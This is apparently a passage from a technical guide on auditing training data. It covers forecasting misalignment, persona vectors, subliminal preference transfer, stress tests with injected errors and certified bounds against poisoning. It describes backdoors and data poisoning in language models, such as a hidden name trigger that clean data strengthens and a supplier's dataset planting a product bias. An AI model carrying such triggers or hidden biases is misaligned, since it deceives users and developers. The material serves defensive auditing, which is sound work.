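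The same signals can help decide which examples to remove. In each round, the method forecasts the risk of each failure, then an AI classifier uses the forecast to review every example and drops those that show a risky behaviour. The process stops when no forecast exceeds the level for harmless data. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection that developers use for fine-tuning. For all four models tested, training on the filtered data led to the smallest increase in misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, or tied for the smallest.

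The benefit of filtering is less clear in open conversation. Another test of GPT-4.1 used Petri, a tool in which an AI investigator holds simulated conversations with the model and AI judges score its behaviour. Misalignment rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, but the error bars overlap. Deleting half the examples at random gave a rise of 0.21, so a smaller dataset was not automatically safer. The formula was fitted to multiple-choice results, which may explain why filtering helped more on those. For now, developers can use such a forecast as a warning before training, but it cannot replace an audit of the finished model.

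Every dataset in the study had 1,000 examples, and the harmful ones contained text that an attentive reader could object to. An auditor that reads text would probably learn little from the lists of numbers used in subliminal learning. A tester can instead look at how the model processes such examples.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed that a character trait such as cruelty or sycophancy corresponds to a direction in a language model's activations, the embeddings that the model computes at each layer. A tester can find that direction and then measure whether the training data pushes the model along it.

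Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find the direction for a trait. The tester writes two opposite instructions, such as one to be cruel and one to be harmless, and has the model answer the same questions under both. An AI judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The tester then averages the activations at one layer over each set of remaining answers and subtracts:

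v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite)

The result v is the persona vector. The original experiments used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, so finding one vector takes little computing.

To screen a dataset, the tester compares each training response with what the model would have written by itself. If x is the question, y is the response in the dataset, y′ is the model's own response, and a(·) is the average activation, the score is

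score(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

A positive score means that the training response lies further in the direction of the trait than the model's own response. Averaging the scores over all examples gives a prediction for the whole dataset. Here is an invented example in which each activation has two numbers and v = (0.8, 0.6).

| Training example | Dataset's response | Model's own response | Difference | Score |
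|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel advice to a user | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| A villain's speech in a story | (5, 4) | (5, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| A soup recipe | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

The first response in the dataset gives cruel advice, and the second is a story with a villain. They have the same activations, so a method that used only the dataset would not distinguish them. But the model already writes such villains when asked for a story, so training on the second response changes little. The average score is 1.6, and nearly all of it comes from the cruel advice.

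Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score on four datasets that were each half normal and half misaligned. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had an AI judge rate how "evil" it had become. The score worked well on bad medical advice and offensive opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. It did better there than influence functions, a slower method that estimates how each example changes the model's parameters. It was less reliable than influence functions on mathematics problems with wrong solutions. The direction for cruelty is apparently less useful for checking such data, even though training on it can also make a model misbehave.

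Computing the score took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Most of the 142 seconds went into generating the model's own responses. Leaving those responses out cut the total to 57 seconds, but this shortcut sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data.

On real data, however, the shortcut gave the best result. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the shortcut ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. The model was never very harmful, and these differences in "evil" score are small.

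A tester may also be able to reuse a persona vector from an earlier version of a model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable vectors after 0.22% of one model's pretraining, and adding them to the finished model's activations still brought out the trait. They did not test whether the vectors could predict a dataset's effect.

### Manipulating Data Features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use activations to predict subliminal effects without fine-tuning the model. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, runs every training example through the untrained model, takes the activations at the last token, and averages them over the n examples. For each layer l, this gives

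h(l) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(l)

The tester then asks the untrained model questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" and adds a multiple of the average to its activations as it answers:

ã(l) = a(l) + α h(l)

The scaling factor α controls how strongly the data influences the answer. If the model now outputs "panda" more often, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

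The method was tested on four datasets that shift a model's preferences without mentioning the preferred thing. Keyword searches found nothing, and neither did GPT-4o when asked to judge the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, named each preferred thing.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
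| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for the panda and the UK are close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but missed almost all of the effect. Its prediction of 22% suggests a mild preference, but the trained model named Reagan nearly every time. For New York City, the method predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply. Training on a comparison dataset with no hidden preference also reduced the New York City rate to 0.8%, so fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the fall.

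The choice of α makes even the good predictions hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the actual result, a tester could not do the same, because that result is unknown before training. If it means the highest rate, the method can never predict a fall in the rate, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In one test with 32 of the Reagan examples, the prediction rose from 18.8% at α = 1 to 21.4% at α = 2, then fell to 3.2% at α = 3, where the model had started to produce repetitive nonsense. A fairer test would choose α using datasets whose effects are already known, then use the same value on new ones.

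The method also predicted how often the model would respond unsafely to attack prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model did so 40.75% of the time. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety, the rate was 44.85%, and the prediction was 52.10%. For instructions that included safety topics, the rate was 41.85%, and the prediction was 47.25%. The method correctly ranked the first dataset as riskier but overestimated both increases.

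A prediction for the panda dataset took about 7 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 42 minutes for the fine-tuning run. For a model and dataset of this size, a team could run the fine-tuning and measure the result instead. The time saved matters more with a larger model or many candidate datasets.

In these preference tests, every training example came from a source with the hidden preference, which made the signal easy to find. As few as four examples were enough to predict an increase for Reagan. If only 1% of a dataset carried the signal, it would be only 1% as strong in the average, and the method might fail to detect it. Wang and colleagues left such mixtures to future work.

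### Clean data can strengthen poison

Mixtures can also behave in ways that their separate parts do not suggest. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect, whereas the count-or-share test described earlier only allows for the effect to stay the same or weaken.

In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to questions that all contained a certain name. A student model fine-tuned on only these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same teacher wrote without the German instruction, the student answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they contained the name, and none if they did not. No training example contained a German word. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so the extra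 training time does not explain the result.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the behaviour ambiguous. Each has both the name and the number task, and the model tends to link the behaviour to the task, the larger and more obvious feature. An ordinary conversation contains no number task, so the behaviour doesn't appear. The clean examples have the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only feature that can account for it. The name then triggers the behaviour in any conversation.

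This explanation fits several other results. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. It was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data, and general instructions unrelated to number lists did not produce it. The same pattern appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding correctly labelled images raised the backdoor's success rate on unpoisoned digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

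Clean data does not always have this effect. One of the models learned the behaviour without any clean data when there were enough poisoned examples, but no amount of clean data made up for having too few. The language-model experiments used two small models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens in pretraining or with much larger models.

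This can also happen without an attacker. Some developers fine-tune on examples of cheating paired with an instruction to cheat, so that the model learns to cheat only when instructed. Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained only on such examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, close to the 4.3% rate before this training. When four-fifths of the data were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at about the original level under a normal one. A team that tested only the cheating examples would have concluded that they were almost harmless.

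### Testing the final mixture

Clarke and colleagues conclude that a tester cannot always judge part of a dataset without the rest, which is also a problem for the prediction methods. A persona-vector score depends only on one example and the untrained model, so it stays the same whatever else is in the dataset. The method in *Manipulating Data Features* averages over all the examples, so adding clean data should shrink the predicted effect even when the real effect grows. The auditor in *Alignment Forecasting* can search the whole mixture, but the questions used to measure its success contained no planted triggers. None of the three papers tested its method on a mixture like Clarke's.

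This could happen with the customer-service company's dataset, in which the staff's answers and the supplier's cover the same task in the same format. Suppose the supplier's examples subtly favour its own products and also share a harmless feature, such as a standard greeting in every question. A model trained on those examples alone might show no preference, while one trained on the full dataset might learn to favour the supplier's products whenever a customer uses that greeting.

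The company should therefore run its main trial on all 20,000 examples, not only the supplier's, with the baseline from its specification. It should ask each of its 200 neutral questions both normally and with the features that set the supplier's examples apart, which the word-frequency comparison can help find. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the sources, though they have not tested whether this prevents the effect. If the company later adds or drops a source, it needs to run the trial again because the mixture has changed.

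## Adding errors on purpose to see what breaks

A tester can add errors to a dataset and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. This sensitivity test doesn't require knowing which existing examples are bad. Some errors barely affect the model, so the result can help a team decide which faults to clean first. Adding known errors can also show how many of them a detector finds, which a later section covers.

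### How to run a stress test

1. Set aside a clean test set and leave it unchanged throughout.
2. Copy the training set and add one kind of error at a chosen rate, such as wrong labels on 5% of the examples.
3. Train a proxy model on the original training set and another on the altered copy.
4. Score both models on the test set and record the difference.
5. Repeat this at other error rates, and several times at each rate with different random seeds.

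The tester also has to decide where the errors fall. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration tool for tables, lets errors fall completely at random, depend on another column, or depend on the value in the altered column itself. Income figures, for instance, might be missing because of a random software fault, because self-employed people often skip the question, or because people with high incomes prefer not to state them.

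### Reading the curve

Plotting the model's score against the error rate gives a curve. Here is an invented one:

| Share of values altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Maurino (2026), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, proposes three ways to summarise such a curve. One is the correlation between error rate and score, with its sign reversed so that a positive number means errors do harm. Here it is 0.90. Another is the average relative change,

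(1/e_max) ∫ (p(e) − p₀)/p₀ de

where p(e) is the score at error rate e, p₀ is the score without added errors, and the integral runs from 0 to the highest rate, e_max. For this curve the result is −0.086, so the model lost an average of 8.6% of its original accuracy over the whole range.

The last summary is the slope of a straight line fitted to each stretch where the curve only rises or only falls. This curve falls throughout, so it has one slope, a loss of 0.32 percentage points for each extra percentage point of errors. But between 60% and 80% the loss is 0.9 points, nearly three times as much, so the tester should look at the curve as well as the summaries.

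The error rates should also match the specification. The customer-service company's limit for a planted trigger is 1.5% of its dataset, so a curve whose lowest nonzero error rate is 20% would be of little use.

Adding errors can even improve a model's score. Maurino added errors to records of 12,330 visits to an online shop and trained 14 kinds of model to predict which visitors would buy something. Only 44 of the 728 combinations of model, error and altered columns produced a statistically significant change in F1 score that averaged more than 5%. In 40 of those 44, the score rose.

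These results don't show that errors are good for models. One type of linear classifier accounted for 34 of the 44 cases. In one of them, its F1 score averaged 87% above the score without added errors. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the original score must have been below 0.54 in at least some runs, which means the classifier was already doing badly. Maurino suggests that the altered values may have made the rare buyers easier to separate from other people. The classifier's settings may also have been unsuitable, because every model used its software's defaults. A tester who sees a curve rise this steeply should first check whether the proxy model works properly on the original data.

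### How many repeats are enough

Two training runs on the same data can give different scores, so a single comparison may reflect only chance. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) removed errors instead of adding them, but the same statistics apply. They trained a classifier on recordings of brain activity with and without replacing outliers, using 20 random splits into training and test data. Six of the splits gave improvements of 2.5, 4.3, 3.4, 3.8, 4.0 and 3.6 percentage points. These six have an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

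Both models in each pair should use the same split, so that an unusually easy test set helps both equally. If s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the smallest change worth detecting, the number of repeats needed is roughly

n ≈ (2.8 s/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 1 percentage point, detecting a one-point loss takes about 8 repeats, and detecting a half-point loss takes about 32. The formula slightly underestimates the repeats needed when n is small. Repeated splits of one dataset also share many examples, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

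Testing many kinds of error also makes false findings more likely. If 20 kinds of error have no effect and the tests are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level. Maurino therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the reported results, as did Li and colleagues.

### Errors confined to one subgroup

Even with enough repeats, overall accuracy can hide serious damage. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past loans to predict who will repay, and 500 of the borrowers were under 25. A tester gives 200 loans chosen at random the wrong label. In a separate test, the tester instead changes the labels of 200 borrowers under 25 from "repaid" to "defaulted". The accuracies are invented, and the test set has the same mix of ages as the training data.

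| Borrowers | No added errors | Random errors | Errors only among under-25s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over (95%) | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Under 25 (5%) | 90% | 89% | 70% |
| Everyone | 90% | 89% | 89% |

Overall accuracy falls by one point in both tests. But when the errors affect only younger borrowers, the model gets 30% of its predictions for them wrong, up from 10%. Younger borrowers make up 5% of the test set, so this 20-point drop in their accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

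The tester should score each subgroup separately, which requires enough test examples from each. With 100 younger borrowers in the test set, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 500, the margin is about 4 points.

### Earlier tools

The most harmful errors may depend on a combination of columns that nobody thought to check, rather than on an obvious column such as age. Earlier tools mostly left testers to choose which errors to add. In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2021) describe an engineer who replaced missing ages with zero, which made a model treat those people as toddlers. Their software trains a model on clean data and corrupts only the test data. This shows how faulty inputs affect the trained model's predictions, but not how faulty training data would affect the model itself.

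*CleanML* mostly used datasets with real errors and compared models before and after cleaning. Its only artificial errors were wrong labels on 5% of the examples in every class, in the largest class only, or in the smallest only. *REIN* (Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schöning, 2023) compared 38 methods of finding or repairing errors on 14 datasets, most of them with artificial errors. It added many of these errors with BART, a program that introduces errors into databases. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) notes that BART does not evaluate machine-learning models. *JENGA*, *CleanML* and *REIN* do, but none searches for the most damaging pattern of errors.

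### How SAVAGE searches for the worst pattern

Zhu and colleagues wrote SAVAGE, a program that runs this search on tables. One reason they looked beyond random errors was that they had found predictable gaps in 91% of the census columns, as described earlier.

SAVAGE represents each possible kind of error with a dependency graph, a diagram of what the error depends on. Suppose gaps in a lender's repayment records are more common for certain groups and outcomes. Arrows then run from the borrower's group, the true outcome, and a random number to the recorded outcome. For selection bias, the arrows lead instead to a marker for whether the row enters the dataset. The graph covers only how errors arise, so it leaves out the reasons people default.

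A corruption template turns the graph into a rule with adjustable settings. For missing outcomes, the rule is

recorded outcome = missing, if group = g, true outcome = y and N ≤ p

recorded outcome = true outcome, otherwise

where N is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each row. The setting p is therefore the chance that a matching row loses its outcome. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, p is 0.95 for minority applicants whose applications the lender rejected, and nobody else's record is affected. Conditions can also be ranges, such as ages from 30 to 40.

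The program then looks for the graph G and settings θ that give the lowest score:

min over G { min over θ of Ψ(A(D_G,θ)) }

Here D_G,θ is the corrupted training set, A is the whole learning method, including any data cleaning, and Ψ is the resulting model's score on the test set. The tester limits how much of the data the errors may affect.

The outer search, over graphs, is a beam search. It starts with rules that depend on one column and keeps the few that do the most damage. It then extends each with every second column, again keeps the most damaging, and continues adding columns until the damage stops growing or the rules reach a maximum length. For example, if type of work did the most damage by itself, the next round would combine it with age, gender and race. The search can miss two columns that do harm only in combination, because both may be dropped in the first round.

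For each graph, an inner search chooses the settings, such as the age range and the value of p. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier attempts where to look next. After some random attempts, the program separates the most damaging settings from the rest. It then tries the settings with the highest ratio

g(θ)/l(θ)

where g(θ) estimates how common settings like θ are among the damaging attempts, and l(θ) how common they are among the others. The search needs only the final score, so it works with any combination of cleaning software and model.

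Every attempt requires training a model, so Zhu and colleagues shorten the search, partly by considering only errors that depend on both the label and the altered column. In one experiment, this reduced the number of graphs from 5,619 to 1,769 without losing any of the 16 most harmful.

The search can use a fast proxy pipeline first, then adjust only the settings for the slower one. On 30,000 mortgage applications, the search took about 10 minutes with a standard method of filling gaps as the proxy. Adjusting the settings for DiffPrep, a slower automatic cleaning program, took another 14 minutes, whereas searching with DiffPrep from the start took more than three hours. For two other cleaning programs, searching through the proxy and searching directly gave AUROC scores that differed by less than 0.01.

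SAVAGE searches for the changes that do the most damage within a budget, while the dataset robustness r is the smallest number of changes that causes a stated failure. If SAVAGE causes that failure by altering 1,000 rows, r is at most 1,000. If it finds no failure, r could still be small, because SAVAGE tries only some of the possible changes. Proving that no small change can do harm requires the methods in the next section.

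### Damage compared with random errors

Zhu and colleagues report severe damage from corrupting around 5% of the data, but their detailed comparison with random errors starts at 10%. That comparison uses Adult, a dataset of census records for predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The errors were missing values, which an automatic cleaning program, BoostClean, tried to repair before training. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each figure for random errors is the worst result from 100 attempts.

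| Model | Errors | 10% of rows | 30% of rows | 50% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Neural network | Random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | SAVAGE | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank people in the wrong order. Missing values can cause this if whether a value is missing depends on the label. Suppose the education column is blank for most graduates with high incomes. The graduates whose education is still recorded mostly have low incomes, so the model may learn that a degree predicts a low income.

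SAVAGE also found more damaging error patterns than those experts had chosen by hand. On a diabetes dataset with 905 rows, a model trained on the original data had an F1 score of 0.95. Hand-written patterns of missing values from an earlier benchmark, Shades-of-Null, lowered the score to 0.88 when 10% of the data was affected. SAVAGE lowered it to 0.81 by removing values for people who had diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With 30% affected, the score was 0.87 for the hand-written pattern and 0.36 for SAVAGE. The hand-written patterns did not allow missing values to depend on the diagnosis.

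Replacing missing values with a column's median always did worse than using its mean. In a column of zeros and ones, removing a few values can switch the median from 1 to 0 but shifts the mean only slightly.

Structured errors can also break statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction gives a range for each prediction that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. With a stated share of 95%, missing values in about a fifth of the training rows reduced the actual share to 91.7% for the standard method. A version designed for such data did worse, at 89%.

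Because SAVAGE picks the worst result from many attempts on the same test set, chance may exaggerate the damage. Chance could hardly explain a difference of 0.27 on a dataset as large as Adult, but it matters more on a dataset with only 905 rows. A tester can check by rerunning the chosen error pattern with new seeds and on test examples the search never used.

### Implausible errors and missing ones

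The worst pattern within a budget may never occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues leave it to the tester to judge whether each rule is realistic, and the tester can exclude those that aren't and search again. For missing values in an input column, the tester can also look for the pattern in the real dataset. If people who match the rule have far more missing values than everyone else, the dataset may already have the fault. This check doesn't work for selection bias, because the affected rows are absent from the dataset.

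A stress test also covers only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. Zhu and colleagues tested missing values, wrong labels and selection bias, and their search altered one column at a time, so it would not have found a planted trigger or a set of duplicates. Li and colleagues preferred real errors for *CleanML* because artificial ones can overstate or understate the effect errors have in practice. But a dataset with real errors usually has no perfectly clean version to compare with.

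Stress tests have a similar problem, because the original dataset may already contain errors. In RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned pages discussed earlier, about 10.5% of the original labels were wrong. A curve of model performance for that dataset would therefore start at about 10.5% wrong labels. If performance fell most steeply over the first few percent, the curve would not show it, and the dataset would look more robust than it is.

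### The same errors in three models

The effect of adding errors also depends on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three simple classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They trained on 8,000 images from each dataset and tested on 2,000. Two classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), separate classes with straight boundaries. The third, a random forest, combined the predictions of 100 decision trees.

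In one test, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images were given a random wrong label. In another, a small white square was added to the same share of images, which were all labelled as one class. The table shows the results at 20%, with losses in percentage points. Backdoor success is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class after the square was added.

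| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Loss from wrong labels | Loss from backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.4% |
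| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

Wrong labels barely affected the random forest, but it learned the backdoor perfectly. A likely reason is that random mistakes differ from image to image, so the trees can outvote each other's errors, while the square always comes with the same label, so most trees learn the same rule. A tester who measured only accuracy would have judged the random forest the safest of the three.

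Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so the small differences mean little. With 2,000 test images, an accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, which is larger than any drop in the random forest's accuracy on MNIST. The gap between the random forest and the linear models is too large to dismiss as noise. The results also don't show how much poison the backdoor attack needs, because it succeeded at least 96.7% of the time even at the lowest rate tested, about 400 images.

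### Choosing a proxy for the stress test

A tester who used the random forest as a proxy for logistic regression would expect 20% wrong labels on MNIST to lower accuracy by less than one point, but the actual loss was about seven. A proxy of the same type as the intended model is probably safer. Zhu and colleagues found that decision trees and random forests, which make decisions in similar ways, gave similar rankings of data-cleaning methods.

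Training settings can also affect the result. In the study of small training runs described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets depended more on the learning rate than on the other settings they varied, such as how many examples the model processes at each step. They argue that a fair comparison should tune the settings separately for each dataset. In a stress test with fixed settings, the altered copy can look better or worse just because the settings suit one copy better than the other. Repeating the test at two or three learning rates would show whether the result depends on the learning rate.

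If the budget allows, the tester can use the proxy to pick the one or two most harmful versions of the dataset, then train the intended model on them. This takes only a few full training runs, and it measures the effects of the most important errors directly instead of estimating them with the proxy.

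## Calculating how few changed examples would alter a prediction

A search such as SAVAGE can give only an upper bound on the dataset robustness r. To show that a prediction is safe, a tester needs a lower bound, a number of changes that provably cannot alter it. For linear classifiers, a tester can calculate both bounds without running an attack. Most methods for neural networks either require a special training procedure or indicate only roughly which predictions are at risk.

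### RobustRange

Gupta and colleagues' program RobustRange calculates both bounds for linear classifiers with two classes. The tester picks one input, the target, and the answer an attacker would want for it. RobustRange estimates how few training labels would have to change for some linear classifier to match every label and give the attacker's answer for the target.

A linear classifier computes w · x + b for an input x and answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let yᵢ be the label of training example xᵢ, and y_t the attacker's answer for the target x_t. The smallest number of label changes is the solution to

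minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ

subject to y_t(w · x_t + b) > 0, and yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) + Mzᵢ > 0 for every i

where each zᵢ is 0 or 1 and M is a large number. If zᵢ is 0, the classifier must agree with label i. If zᵢ is 1, the large M lets the classifier disagree, at the cost of one label change. Because each zᵢ must be a whole number, this is an integer program.

Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether fewer than a given number of label changes would alter a prediction is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of changes, but a fast method that always found the smallest set would also solve many other problems that experts believe have no fast solution. One of these is finding the fewest points in a network that together touch every line. The proof shows how to turn any network into a training set for which the fewest label changes that would alter the prediction equals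 that number of points.

RobustRange therefore solves the integer program only on small parts of the dataset. Suppose three parts need at least 3, 2 and 0 label changes to alter the prediction. A classifier for the whole dataset also has to fit each part, so the whole dataset needs at least 5 changes. This lower bound can be far below the true number because each part may use a different boundary. If a part has fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, and the part adds nothing to the total.

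To find an upper bound on r, the program adds many copies of the target, labeled with the attacker's answer, and trains a classifier. If the classifier gives that answer for the target, the program counts the original labels that differ from the classifier's predictions. Changing those labels would make the classifier fit the data perfectly, so r is at most this count.

### Results on 15 datasets

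In the earlier example of a handwritten "0" that a linear classifier could misclassify as "4", the two training examples to relabel were also zeros. The training set had 1,404 zeros and fours. The table shows the average bounds for this dataset and four others. The last column shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's answer after the researchers changed the labels counted in the upper bound and retrained it.

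| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Attacker's answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (D or O) | 1,335 | 0.7 | 38 | 55% |
| Digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 1.0 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The lower bound averaged below 1 on 11 of the 15 datasets, so it rarely rules out an attack. It can still be useful for individual inputs. On the census data, it was zero for about 85% of the test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them.

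The upper bound shows that a suitable classifier exists, but actual training may produce a different one. On the digits, retraining produced the prediction the attacker wanted only 17% of the time.

Both bounds also require the classifier to match every label, which is often impossible on real data. For the film reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 with a standard deviation of 24. Because it barely varied between targets, most of the count probably comes from reviews that a linear classifier gets wrong anyway. The relabelling method of Yang and colleagues, which uses knowledge of the learner, proposed an average of only 67 changes on the same data, and 61% of its proposals changed the prediction after retraining.

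The lower bound is therefore guaranteed only for linear learners that fit every training label. A learner that tolerates some training errors could change its prediction after fewer label changes. The same requirement may explain why a common cleaning method, which corrects labels that disagree with their nearest neighbours, lowered the average upper bound on 13 of the 15 datasets. Cleaning leaves fewer labels that a linear classifier can't fit, so the upper bound falls even if the dataset is no easier to attack.

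Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone refused a loan could also use the method to find the few training labels that, if changed, might have reversed the decision, and challenge any that are wrong.

### Which images are easy to poison

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* looks for signs that a neural network's prediction is vulnerable to poisoning. It begins with 900 attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The attacker tried to make the model assign each of 100 plane pictures to each of the nine other classes, and could slightly alter 1% of the training images but not their labels.

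With eight trials of each attack, the average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

One sign of vulnerability is that models often misclassify an image during normal training. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures this by training M models for N passes through the data and recording each model's prediction f after every pass:

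EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

The term in the sum is 1 if the prediction for image x matches its true label y, and 0 otherwise. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100 models for 40 passes each, so every image received 4,000 predictions. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.0275.

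The models almost always misclassified that last car even without an attack, which could exaggerate the effect of EPA. Another experiment avoided this by using only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The researchers retrained only the last layer of an existing model. The stronger of two attacks succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones.

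The model's final confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, two groups of planes had average confidences of 0.9985 and 0.9999, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second.

EPA requires the true label of each test image. A variant, the dominant prediction score (DPS), uses the most frequent prediction instead:

DPS = max over y of (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

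The most frequent prediction was correct for 80% of all images and for 99.55% of the fifth with the highest DPS, so the two scores are nearly equal for that fifth.

The evidence for both scores is correlational and sometimes weak. For 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern sometimes reversed. In one test, attacks succeeded on 66% of high-EPA targets and 25% of low-EPA ones. The researchers think the models had too few examples per class to learn stable predictions.

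The scores are also valid only if the tester starts with clean data. If the dataset already contains successful poison, models might consistently give the attacker's answer, and the target could have a high DPS.

### Poisoning distance and the budget bound

EPA gives one score per image, but an image may be easier to push into one wrong class than another. The poisoning distance allows for this. If w is the parameters of a trained model, y_p the attacker's chosen class, and g the gradient for that class, it is

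δ = min { η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = y_p }

or the smallest single step, in the direction given by g, that makes the model choose y_p. A larger distance suggests a harder attack.

The budget bound estimates how much poison would be needed to keep the model at the parameters w_p that it reaches after this step. It adapts a theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu:

τ = max { (w_p · ḡ) / W((c − 1)/e), 0 }

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the clean training examples at w_p, c is the number of classes, and e is about 2.718. W is Lambert's function, where W(a) is the number u for which u × eᵘ = a. The clean examples' gradient moves the model away from w_p, and the poisoned examples have to offset it. The denominator is a limit on how much each poisoned example can contribute. With ten classes it is about 1.10, so a numerator of 0.0022 gives a bound of 0.2%, or 100 of 50,000 images.

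τ is a lower bound on the poison needed to hold the model at one particular set of parameters. Other parameters might give the same wrong answer with less poison, so τ is not a lower bound on r. The original theorem covers linear models with two classes, and the researchers apply a more general form to neural networks.

In the experiments, both measures were usually higher for classes that were harder to induce. For planes, the hardest class to induce had an average distance of 0.119 and a budget bound of 0.24%, and attacks succeeded 57% of the time. For the easiest class, the average distance was 0.105, the bound was 0.19%, and attacks succeeded 74% of the time. For horses, both measures were lower for the hardest class than for the easiest.

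Both measures are quick to compute once the tester has a trained model. For one image and all nine wrong classes, computing the distance took 1.3 seconds and computing the budget bound took about 30 seconds. The measures are therefore most useful for choosing which predictions to examine more closely.

### Certificates from voting models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a proof for neural networks by training many models instead of one:

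1. Compute a hash from the contents of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k partitions.
2. Train a separate model on each partition.
3. Give each new input to all k models and take the most common answer.

Adding or removing a training example affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result survives

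⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

additions or removals, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, it counts as having one extra vote.

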